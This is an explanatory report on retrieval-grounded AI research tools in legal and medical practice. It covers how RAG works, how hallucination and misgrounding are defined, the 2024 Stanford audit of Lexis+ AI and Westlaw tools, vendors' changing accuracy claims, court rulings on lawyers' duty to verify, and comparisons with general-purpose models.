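# Retrieval-grounded AI tools in legal and medical practice: audits, sanctions, regulation and safeguards

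## How retrieval-grounded tools work and how their errors are classified

Retrieval-grounded AI tools are research products for professionals that answer a question in prose and link the answer to documents. A lawyer who asks about a filing deadline gets a few paragraphs that cite rules and cases, and a physician who asks about an antibiotic gets a recommendation that cites journal articles or a guideline. Earlier legal and medical databases returned a list of documents for the user to read. The newer tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Vendors have marketed RAG as a way to eliminate, or nearly eliminate, the false statements that language models produce. Whether it does so depends partly on measurement and partly on what counts as an error.

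### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini write an answer by making one prediction after another. They learn to do this by adjusting billions of numerical weights over a very large body of text, and the weights mostly hold patterns from that text rather than the text itself. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools by researchers at Stanford and Yale, compares a model working from its weights alone to a student taking a closed-book exam.

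A citation to an American case has a fixed form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page and a year. A language model that has processed millions of citations can fill in this form for a case that never existed. Lawyers call the result a fabricated citation, and it looks no different from a real one. Joel Hron, the technology chief of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, writes in *Rebuilding for the Agent Era* (2026) that language models also store no up-to-date or verifiable knowledge of the law. A court may overrule a case after training ends, and even a correct answer from the model's weights comes with no document for the reader to open.

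RAG lets a model answer questions as in an open-book exam, rather than from memory alone. Magesh and colleagues give the example of asking what year *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, was decided. A model alone will probably get the year right because the case is famous, but for an obscure case it may give a plausible but wrong year. A RAG system first looks up the case in a legal database and gives the model the record.

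### From question to cited answer

One question Magesh and colleagues put to the legal tools was whether an employer in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Ohio and Michigan, must accommodate a disability that makes it hard for an employee to get to work. A typical RAG system handles such a question in five steps.

1. **Query.** The software takes the question as typed. It may rewrite the question into search terms, or add a filter for the court or the date.
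2. **Search.** A keyword search looks for documents that contain "accommodate" and "commute", and can miss an opinion whose author wrote "travel to the workplace". A search by meaning gets around this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The system computes an embedding *d* for each passage in advance and an embedding *q* for the question. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is near 1 for texts on the same subject and near 0 for unrelated ones. Many systems combine the two kinds of search.
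3. **Selection.** The software ranks the results, filters them and keeps a small number of passages.
4. **Generation.** The model receives the question and the passages together, usually with an instruction to answer from the passages. It still works by predicting words. The passages make some continuations far more likely than before, but they do not switch off the patterns in the weights.
5. **Citation.** The system links statements in the answer to passages. It can have the model insert a marker as it writes, or match sentences to sources afterwards.

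Vendors add their own checks to the essential steps of retrieval and generation. LexisNexis has said that every prompt in Lexis+ AI passes at least five checkpoints, but Magesh and colleagues found little published detail about them. OpenEvidence, a medical tool, rejects any answer it cannot link to a source, according to the company's description as reported by Paragi (2026) in *OpenEvidence*, a personal assessment written for clinicians in Louisiana. Such a check does not establish that the linked paper supports the sentence.

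The newest products are agents that run the sequence more than once. The model plans, searches, reads, and searches again before it drafts. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes its current legal product as using authoritative content from the first step of the reasoning, whereas a simpler design might fetch sources to check a finished answer.

### The main products in law

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis have long held most of the American legal research market. LexisNexis released its first RAG tool, Lexis+ AI, in October 2023, and it drew on the company's whole collection of cases, codes, agency decisions and treatises. Thomson Reuters released its first, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, in November. It searched Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations along with its editors' summaries, and it appeared to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. In January 2024 Thomson Reuters added Ask Practical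 Law AI, which searched only about 90,000 practice resources that attorney editors had written or curated. Magesh and colleagues tested all three tools, none of which is its vendor's flagship today.

The startup Casetext launched CoCounsel, now the flagship at Thomson Reuters, on March 1, 2023 as a legal assistant built on GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters bought the company four months later for $650 million in cash, as LawNext (2026) recounts. Thomson Reuters then integrated CoCounsel into Westlaw and its other products. It also followed AI-Assisted Research with Westlaw Deep Research, which it says can analyze thousands of documents for one question. On August 20, 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) released a new generation of CoCounsel Legal in the United States, an agent built on software from Anthropic. Its Deep Research Verify function checks whether a cited Westlaw or Practical Law source supports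 a given legal assertion.

Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel reaches one million professionals in 107 countries and territories. That figure covers more than lawyers, because CoCounsel is also the name of products for tax, audit and compliance. It may also include inactive users, because Hron wrote in March 2026 that a million users "have access".

LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI with Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026. LawNext (2026) describes a new platform with more than 300 ready-made workflows, such as drafting a motion to dismiss, while LexisNexis' product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, describes the change as a renaming of a product that had evolved. In Protégé Legal AI mode, the company says, all responses rest on LexisNexis sources and link to Shepard's, its service for checking whether later courts have overruled or questioned a case (Westlaw's equivalent is KeyCite). Protégé General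 AI gives subscribers access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the company does not make the same promise for it. Anyone reading a test of the product therefore needs to know which mode the testers used. On October 27, 2026, LexisNexis announced an expansion that makes legal content, news, court dockets, a firm's own documents and verification available from a single prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026).

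The best recent figures on adoption are shares of revenue, which don't show how many lawyers use the tools. The chief executive of RELX, which owns LexisNexis, told investors in July 2026 that AI-enabled products made up about 90% of the value of new LexisNexis sales, and that Lexis+ with Protégé accounted for roughly three-quarters of renewal value. The Global Legal Post's *LexisNexis posts 10% H1 revenue jump as AI drives growth* also quotes him as saying that the number of users was growing faster than the number of subscribing institutions.

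### The main products in medicine

Retrieval-grounded medical tools are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations for a patient's care. The two main tools differ in what they search and how they reach their users.

OpenEvidence, founded in 2021, is free to verified American clinicians, who can sign up without going through their hospital. Paragi says it draws on some 35 million publications, including the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals, Cochrane's systematic reviews and a leading set of cancer guidelines. Its use is much better documented than that of the legal products. A study in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026 followed 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians; the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They sent about 271 million questions between January 2024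 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), and monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that only 13.9% of the questions were about diagnosis, and that treatment and management were much more common. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, where a wrong answer is presumably harder to notice. According to Nonalgorithmic, the share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine.

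Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use, not whether the answers were right. Its user count is still more reliable than the company's own estimate that 40% of physicians use the product, which *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes.

The product also changes quickly. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians in September 2026. The company's Darwin model, announced at the same time, answered every question correctly on MedQA, a test built from medical licensing questions. Any evaluation from before that month tested an older system. Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that the company released an enterprise edition on December 4 that can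 connect to any electronic health record.

UpToDate Expert AI, launched in September 2025, searches a much narrower collection. It answers only from UpToDate, a reference work that experts write and peer reviewers check. According to its publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2025), each answer comes with its assumptions, its source in UpToDate and a step-by-step rationale. HLTH (2026) reported that about 2,000 hospitals had committed to the tool by the end of April 2026. By August, Wolters Kluwer (2026) put the figure at about 2,500 American hospitals and health systems, more than 90% of its enterprise customers in the country. The publisher counts hospitals because they buy the tool, so these figures don't show how many clinicians use it. The August release also added drug dosing for American users, where a small error can injure a patient.

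### Correctness and groundedness

People in the industry define "hallucination" in different ways. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive apparently used the term only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any plausible answer that is completely false. The researchers use a stricter definition, based on grading each answer on two scales.

Answers are graded first for correctness. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question, and incorrect if it contains any factual error. If the tool declines to answer or produces something irrelevant, the grade is a refusal. Correct answers are then graded for groundedness. An answer is grounded if its key statements make valid references to relevant legal documents. It is misgrounded if it misinterprets the sources it cites for those statements or cites sources that do not apply,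 and ungrounded if the key statements have no citation.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, as the Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is about the warnings police must give a suspect before questioning.

| Answer to the question | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
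|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, citing nothing | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

A hallucination is an answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. The *Miranda* answer counts as one, although its legal conclusion is right, because it cites a source that does not support that conclusion. The answer with no citation is classified as incomplete because it contains no false statement but lacks the authority a lawyer needs. By this definition, the 2024 versions of the legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of test questions.

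Computer scientists use "grounded" in a weaker sense, to mean that an answer follows the documents the system gave the model, whether or not those were the right documents. Suppose the search for the commuting question returns only decisions from California, and the model summarizes them faithfully. A computer scientist could call the answer grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded because decisions from another circuit do not govern in Ohio. They grade the search and the writing together, as a lawyer experiences them. A vendor's groundedness score may therefore be accurate without counting any failures of the search.

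Error rates also depend on whether answers or individual statements are counted. An answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong statement, and a claim-level rate is the share of statements that are wrong. If 2% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with ten statements has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one error. The same tool could therefore be described as 98% accurate or as giving a wrong statement in almost one answer in five.

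### The same errors in medicine

The labels also apply in medicine, though not perfectly. Suppose a tool recommends 20 mg of a drug a day and links to a real trial that tested only 10 mg. The answer is misgrounded if 20 mg happens to be the right dose and incorrect if it is not. Either way it is a hallucination, even though the link works.

A tool may accurately summarize a guideline that the medical society has since replaced. The answer is then fully grounded in the computer-science sense. By the stricter standard, it is incorrect if the advice has changed, and arguably misgrounded if the advice is the same, because the cited document no longer applies.

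The scheme is poorly suited to answers that omit a contraindication, which is a condition that makes a drug unsafe for a particular patient. For example, an answer might name the right drug, give the right dose and cite the right paper, but leave out that pregnant women must not take it. Every sentence is true and supported, and Magesh and colleagues count partially correct answers as correct, so this one would be classified as accurate under their rules. They reserve "incomplete" for refusals and missing citations. The rule is tolerable for legal research, where a lawyer will usually read further before acting. Medical evaluations need a separate measure of harmful omissions, and error rates from studies with and without one are not comparable.

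### Why a real citation proves little

A working link to a real document shows that the citation isn't fabricated, but not that the document supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that if only fabricated citations counted as hallucinations, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

Two of their examples, both from Lexis+ AI as it stood in 2024, show that an answer can link to a real case and still be wrong. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. In an answer about abortion law, it relied on the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court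 had overturned. The second error is harder to catch, because a lawyer who checked only whether *Reynolds* existed and was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Searching for an invented case by name will usually expose it within a minute. To catch a misgrounded statement, a reader has to open the source, read enough to understand it, judge whether it still applies, and compare it with the sentence it supposedly supports. Genuine links also make this checking feel unnecessary, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs.

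The editorial that *JAMA* printed with the OpenEvidence study similarly warns physicians that a reference guarantees neither a correct reading of the source nor its relevance to the patient, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language site about medical AI. In medicine, the source may also be weak. A small or badly designed trial can fully support a sentence and still be a poor reason to prescribe. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence addressed this in July 2026 with EvidenceGrade, a feature that rates the cited literature using GRADE, a standard framework for judging the quality of medical evidence. Even a highly rated trial may not have tested the dose in the answer.

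## Four views of what grounding achieves

Vendors say that retrieval from curated sources makes answers reliable enough for professional work. Independent auditors agree that retrieval lowers the error rate, but they find the remaining errors harder to notice. Courts and bar bodies hold that a lawyer must check the work whatever tool produced it, and some clinicians take a similar view of prescribing. Some researchers and practitioners now think that strong general-purpose models match or outperform the specialist products.

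### The vendors' case for curated sources

The vendors' argument starts with the quality of the documents. Valerie McConnell, a vice president at Thomson Reuters, makes it in *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web*. The open web mixes court opinions with blog comments and outdated articles about them. Online opinions do not always have labels separating the majority from the dissent, so a model can report the losing side's reasoning as the court's decision. The web also lacks a citator, a service such as KeyCite or Shepard's. Westlaw supplies the labels and the citator, and McConnell credits it with "a dramatically lower risk of hallucination".

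Vendors also argue that links make the remaining errors easy to correct. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, made this case in a 2024 reply to the Stanford audit. The company had tested AI-Assisted Research on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements, and accuracy was about 90%. Dahn wrote that a lawyer who uses the listed references and KeyCite can usually identify an inaccurate answer quickly. Customers who found errors during testing stayed enthusiastic because the tool saved them hours.

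Wolters Kluwer makes much the same argument about UpToDate Expert AI. Clinicians can open the basis for each answer with one click, which Wolters Kluwer (2025) says lets them "quickly review recommendations" before deciding on care.

The vendors' narrowest claim, that their tools cite real documents, has good support in medicine. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, though they did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

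### How the promises changed

The early claims were stronger. When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, its headline promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but further down the company wrote only that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content". According to Magesh and colleagues, Casetext wrote the same year that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because its controls required it to answer from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all". In an article on JD Supra, which publishes commentary by legal businesses, Casetext argued that lawyers could not trust generative AI "alone" but could trust a product that built on GPT-4 with professional standards in mind.

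In the Thomson Reuters article *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, Westlaw product director Erik Lindberg described hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false" and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". The article also told lawyers to read the cited documents themselves. In February 2024 another executive said that RAG reduced the product's hallucinations "to nearly zero", according to Magesh and colleagues. Dahn gave the figure of 90% accuracy a few months later. The three statements are consistent only if almost none of the inaccurate answers were "completely false", and the company did not publish the grades that would show whether this was so.

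LexisNexis narrowed its promise in stages. In spring 2024, Serena Wellen, a vice president of product management, still claimed "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*. She added that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool could be completely accurate. The promise covered only citations with a link, and she told users to check any citation without one.

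LexisNexis later edited the post, which still carries the date May 3, 2024. It is now titled *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, and in it the company promises that linked citations "are verified and reliable". On its British site, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, the company promises only that "all results have linked legal citations". The original claim was narrow but testable, since anyone can check whether a linked case exists, whereas it is much less clear how to show that a citation is not "reliable".

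At least one lawyer believed the original wording. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a legal technology journal's review of archived web pages, describes a court filing that quoted the post's opening paragraph to explain why the lawyer had relied on Lexis+ AI. The court fined the lawyer $3,500.

The review also found that vendors made different claims. CourtAid, a small company, claimed in December 2023 to be "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination". Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI startups, seems never to have promised this, and it published a benchmark of its own hallucinations in October 2024. The review covers only written marketing, and its author suspects that sales staff and trainers were more optimistic in person.

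By May 2025 LexisNexis said that its product "reduces" the risk. Wellen's *No Surprises* (2025) defined a hallucination as a citation, case or fact that the system fabricates. That definition excludes real cases cited for points they do not support. A year later, in a LexisNexis (2026) announcement, the chief executive of the company's legal business said that legal AI must produce work lawyers can "verify, defend and trust". The same announcement introduced Shepard's Verify, which flags citations that it cannot match to a real document. LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) infers from the company's wording that the feature cannot confirm that a case supports the point it is cited for.

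Thomson Reuters now sells "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a phrase that borrows the legal term for someone who must act in another person's interest. Ashraf and Colbert (2026), in *The Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal Is Here*, give it four conditions:

- The system grounds every output in verified content from the first step of its reasoning.
- Users can trace every citation through a link.
- Users can inspect the reasoning.
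- Confidential data never trains third-party models.

None of these is a standard of accuracy. An answer could meet all four and still misread the case it cites.

Claims about what the tools can do grew even as promises about false statements became more modest. Lindberg had called AI-Assisted Research a starting point for research. Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer 'Fiduciary-Grade' Legal AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the head of Thomson Reuters' legal business said the next CoCounsel would plan and adapt "just as a senior associate would". Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* still claims accuracy above 95% for tools built on curated legal databases, against 60–70% for public AI, and gives no source for either figure.

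In medicine, some claims have been as strong as the early ones in law. When Wolters Kluwer launched UpToDate Expert AI in September 2025, more than a year after the Stanford audit, it said that closing the tool off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*. The next month, it repeated an analyst firm's verdict that every answer "stays grounded without hallucination". The Australian medical news site AusDoc ran an article about OpenEvidence headlined *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI 'that cannot hallucinate'*. Closing off the web keeps bad pages out of the search, but a model can still misread a good one. Wolters Kluwer says it has since released a framework for validating clinical AI.

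### The auditors' case for public testing

The auditors accept that grounding helps but worry about the misgrounded answers that remain. Magesh and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in the legal tools of 2024 than in GPT-4 working without documents. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) says that lawyers buy these tools to shorten the search for authority, so a source that seems authoritative but is irrelevant defeats the purpose.

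Magesh and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawyers. They can check every statement and citation by hand and lose much of the time they hoped to save, or they can trust an AI tool without knowing its risks and neglect their professional duties. The law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product and developed no "hard metrics", because checking the output took so much work that any efficiency gain was difficult to measure.

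If lawyers knew when a particular tool fails, they could concentrate their checking on those cases, which would ease the dilemma. In 2024 the vendors gave researchers no systematic access and published no evaluation results. Thomson Reuters had sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms but had not made it generally available to researchers.

Dahn objected that the Stanford questions included types that Westlaw's users rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because lawyers most need research on those, and because the vendors had claimed to have solved hallucination. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and the mix of questions depends on how reliable lawyers believe the tools to be. This reply seems right within limits, since the study can refute the claim "hallucination-free" without measuring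 everyday errors.

The study's age is a more serious limitation. The LLRX review describes people who still cite it against vendors in 2026 as "foolish and cringe", because both specialist and general-purpose tools have improved so much. The review also says it is equally foolish to believe that current tools never hallucinate. Old results are also a reason to test again. Thomson Reuters and the auditors agreed on this in principle, with Dahn supporting third-party benchmarks and proposing a consortium to maintain them.

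The vendors have since expanded their own testing. McConnell writes that Thomson Reuters runs more than 1,500 tests on each CoCounsel skill every night. *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here* (Hron, 2026) describes CoCoBench, a set of more than 1,000 tasks for which practicing attorneys wrote the questions and model answers. Hron writes that "A standard you cannot measure is just a claim", but he gives no scores for CoCoBench.

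Researchers make similar complaints in medicine. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review with searches up to January 2026, calls the evidence on that product heterogeneous. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes. Improving outcomes is a harder test than accuracy, and perhaps an unfair one for a reference work. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a medical research center, said in the same article that nobody expects reference material to change outcomes by itself.

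### The courts' case for a duty that ignores the tool

A product's error rate hardly matters to a court deciding whether a lawyer behaved properly. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with a faulty brief prepared with CoCounsel in *United States of America v. John C. Farris*. It wrote that the duties of competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use", as quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The Ninth Circuit wrote in *LNU v. Blanche* that a competent and diligent attorney "must also read and reason", according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

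The duty is older than AI. Most American jurisdictions have adopted a version of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the work of nonlawyers. There is also a practical case for applying the same duty whichever tool a lawyer uses. A judge can see who signed a brief but cannot tell which version of which product wrote a sentence in it. If the duty varied with the tool's accuracy, courts would first have to establish that accuracy, and the public information for doing so is limited. A duty based on the signature also stays the same when the product is updated.

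The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify every AI output. LawNext expects such rules to turn citation checkers from a convenience into a near necessity.

People with a duty to verify AI output do not always do so, even in a judge's own office. Thomson Reuters recounts that two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after an intern in one judge's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other's had used Perplexity. Neither was a specialist legal tool.

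Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation it made. On this view, physicians consult the tool but decide for themselves what to prescribe.

### The case for general-purpose models

Ghassemi attributes the success of general-purpose models to their size. She told Spichak that once they can take in text, images and data from specialist fields, they often outperform smaller models built for one purpose. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues reported such a result in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on two standard benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real physicians' queries.

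Both vendors criticized the study. OpenEvidence alleged "irredeemable" flaws, as AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* reported, and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked to use its system to power a competing tool and been refused. Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. Wolters Kluwer objected to the limited sample, which others could not reproduce.

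The most substantial criticism was that general-purpose models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training. Peer reviewers had raised this before publication, and the team added the 100 real questions in response. Ghassemi and Rodman, who had no part in the study, found those questions the most compelling part of the study, although Ghassemi noted that physicians may have preferred the general models partly for their more fluent writing. OpenEvidence came out ahead in a later preprint, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

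Steptoe's newsletter describes off-the-shelf models as "capable legal researchers on their own" and points out that most statutes, rules and reported decisions are available free somewhere outside Westlaw. It recommends having the model fetch each cited document in full and then compare every quotation, citation and description with the original.

A general-purpose model that searches the web and writes from what it finds is also grounded, so the dispute is about whether a proprietary collection adds enough to justify its price. The Stanford comparison does not settle this, because GPT-4 had no documents to work from. McConnell's point about citators is the vendors' best reply. Steptoe's procedure should catch a quotation that does not appear in a case, but the model has to find the later case to detect that a court has overruled an opinion, because the opinion's own text does not show it.

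Vendors are selling retrieval-grounded tools and general-purpose models together. In LexisNexis's Protégé, a Shepard's agent verifies and links the citations that general-purpose models produce. Thomson Reuters announced in August 2026 that lawyers can use the new CoCounsel from within Claude. Rodman also uses both, looking up drug doses in OpenEvidence and turning to a general-purpose model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

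### Where the views agree and where they part

The four views can all be true in moderate form. Retrieval may reduce errors without eliminating them, the person who signs the work may have to check for those that remain, and a general-purpose model with good search may do as well as a specialist product. Vendors and auditors also give similar advice. Lindberg called AI-Assisted Research a starting point, and Magesh and colleagues recommend using such tools as the first step of legal research. Hron fully accepts the courts' position, writing that responsibility sits "with the professional, not the tool".

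There is less agreement about the burden of checking. Thomson Reuters' *Why source quality determines AI reliability in legal work* criticizes general-purpose tools because attorneys end up verifying every output, which it calls "time-consuming and counterproductive". Yet courts expect the same verification from users of the company's own CoCounsel, and Thomson Reuters recommends it elsewhere. The company's announcement of the new CoCounsel also quotes a law firm executive's praise that lawyers are "not wasting time second-guessing the results". A specialist tool can only make checking faster if lawyers still check everything. More of its errors will reach clients and courts if lawyers check less because they trust it.

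Five questions divide the groups:

1. How often do the tools err? Thomson Reuters' internal figure and the Stanford results differ in the questions asked, the definition of an error and who did the grading. In medicine, the two comparisons with general-purpose models point in opposite directions.
2. Why do they err? If bad sources cause most errors, a curated collection is the right remedy. If models often misread good sources, a stronger model may matter more than a better library.
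3. Do professionals catch the errors? Dahn says they usually can, and quickly, while the auditors expect many to slip through. Satisfied customers cannot settle this, because they can report only the errors they noticed.
4. Who should carry the duty? Courts place it on the person who signs. The auditors reply that lawyers cannot judge a tool's risks without information that only its vendor holds, so vendors should have to disclose more. Vendors mostly endorse the courts' answer, which is also the cheaper one for them.
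5. Which safeguards work? A check that a case exists will catch a fabricated citation but not a misgrounded one. Deep Research Verify and Steptoe's procedure both have software compare a statement with its source, and so depend on a model reading that source correctly. A careful human reader can catch both kinds of error, at the cost of some of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

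## How often legal research tools are wrong

Nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for Thomson Reuters' and LexisNexis's current flagship research products. Magesh and colleagues' spring 2024 study is still the fullest measurement, but the vendors have since replaced the products it tested. Later tests of newer tools all found errors, but each was limited to smaller vendors, one kind of question, or a handful of questions. The percentages in these tests measure different things, so a lower figure in a later test does not show that the tools have improved.

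### The Stanford test of 2024

The researchers registered 202 questions publicly on March 22, 2024, and had tried only one of them on a tool beforehand. Registration kept them from choosing questions afterwards according to how badly the tools did. They took 20 questions from an existing legal benchmark and 20 from a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162. The set had four parts:

- 80 general research questions, including bar exam questions and questions about what a court decided in a given case
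- 70 questions tied to a place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree or cases that later courts overturned
- 22 questions with a false premise, one of which asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 questions of simple recall, such as who wrote a particular opinion

The team pasted each question into a new conversation in each product. They ran Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from May 23 to 27. For comparison, they ran the April 2024 "Turbo" version of GPT-4 without any documents. They told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to give wrong answers when it would otherwise have been more cautious.

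One of three graders marked each answer by hand. A fourth person then graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the earlier marks, and agreed with them 85.4% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The kappa here was 0.77, which is good for work of this kind, though the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

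The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers by dividing the hallucinated share by the sum of the accurate and hallucinated shares. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports the 43% figure for GPT-4.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
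| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 57% accurate or incomplete | | 43% | at least 43% |

All three legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the advantage looks much smaller for two of them in the last column. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate largely because it seldom gave a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers the two Thomson Reuters products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI did clearly better. A refusal is still preferable to a false answer, because the lawyer loses time but isn't misled.

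With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate and between 6 and 7 points for Westlaw's 33%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Answer length explains part of it, but Westlaw's answers were only 60% longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, while its hallucination rate was about twice as high.

Errors were slightly more common on questions tied to a place or time, but the tools also made many errors on general research questions, including ones from the bar exam. They did best on questions with false premises. When one question wrongly assumed that a six-year time limit applied to certain whistleblower claims, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute.

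### What the errors looked like

Several of the published Westlaw errors state the opposite of what a court decided. In one answer, the tool said that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of part of the loan money, and it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The Court had held that it does not. A lawyer who relied on the answer would have cited a real and important case that contradicted their argument.

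Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law criminalizing unauthorized camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but left out that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake with one of Thomson Reuters' own articles. Its answer was that people under domestic violence restraining orders can be barred from buying firearms in the Fifth Circuit, but according to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on their possessing firearms unconstitutional.

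Some errors could be caught without research, such as Westlaw's claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. The *Robers* answer contains nothing so plainly impossible.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's own research tool. In a statement printed in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not built to do. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, agreed. He put one of the study's questions to Westlaw and got the right answer, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis*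 (2024).

The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and that it marketed Practical Law for general legal research. After the first version came out, the company granted access, and the team added the Westlaw results within days. The company's objection had been fair, since a tool that searches only practice articles will fail on many questions about cases. But the new results hardly helped the company, because Westlaw gave about twice as many hallucinated answers as Ask Practical Law AI, as well as about twice as many accurate ones.

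LexisNexis told Law360 Pulse that the researchers had not contacted it beforehand and that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate, as Lerner reported. But LexisNexis (2024) also repeated the study's finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated "more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI" when it gave a responsive answer. The company had released a second generation of Lexis+ AI just after the researchers finished testing the first.

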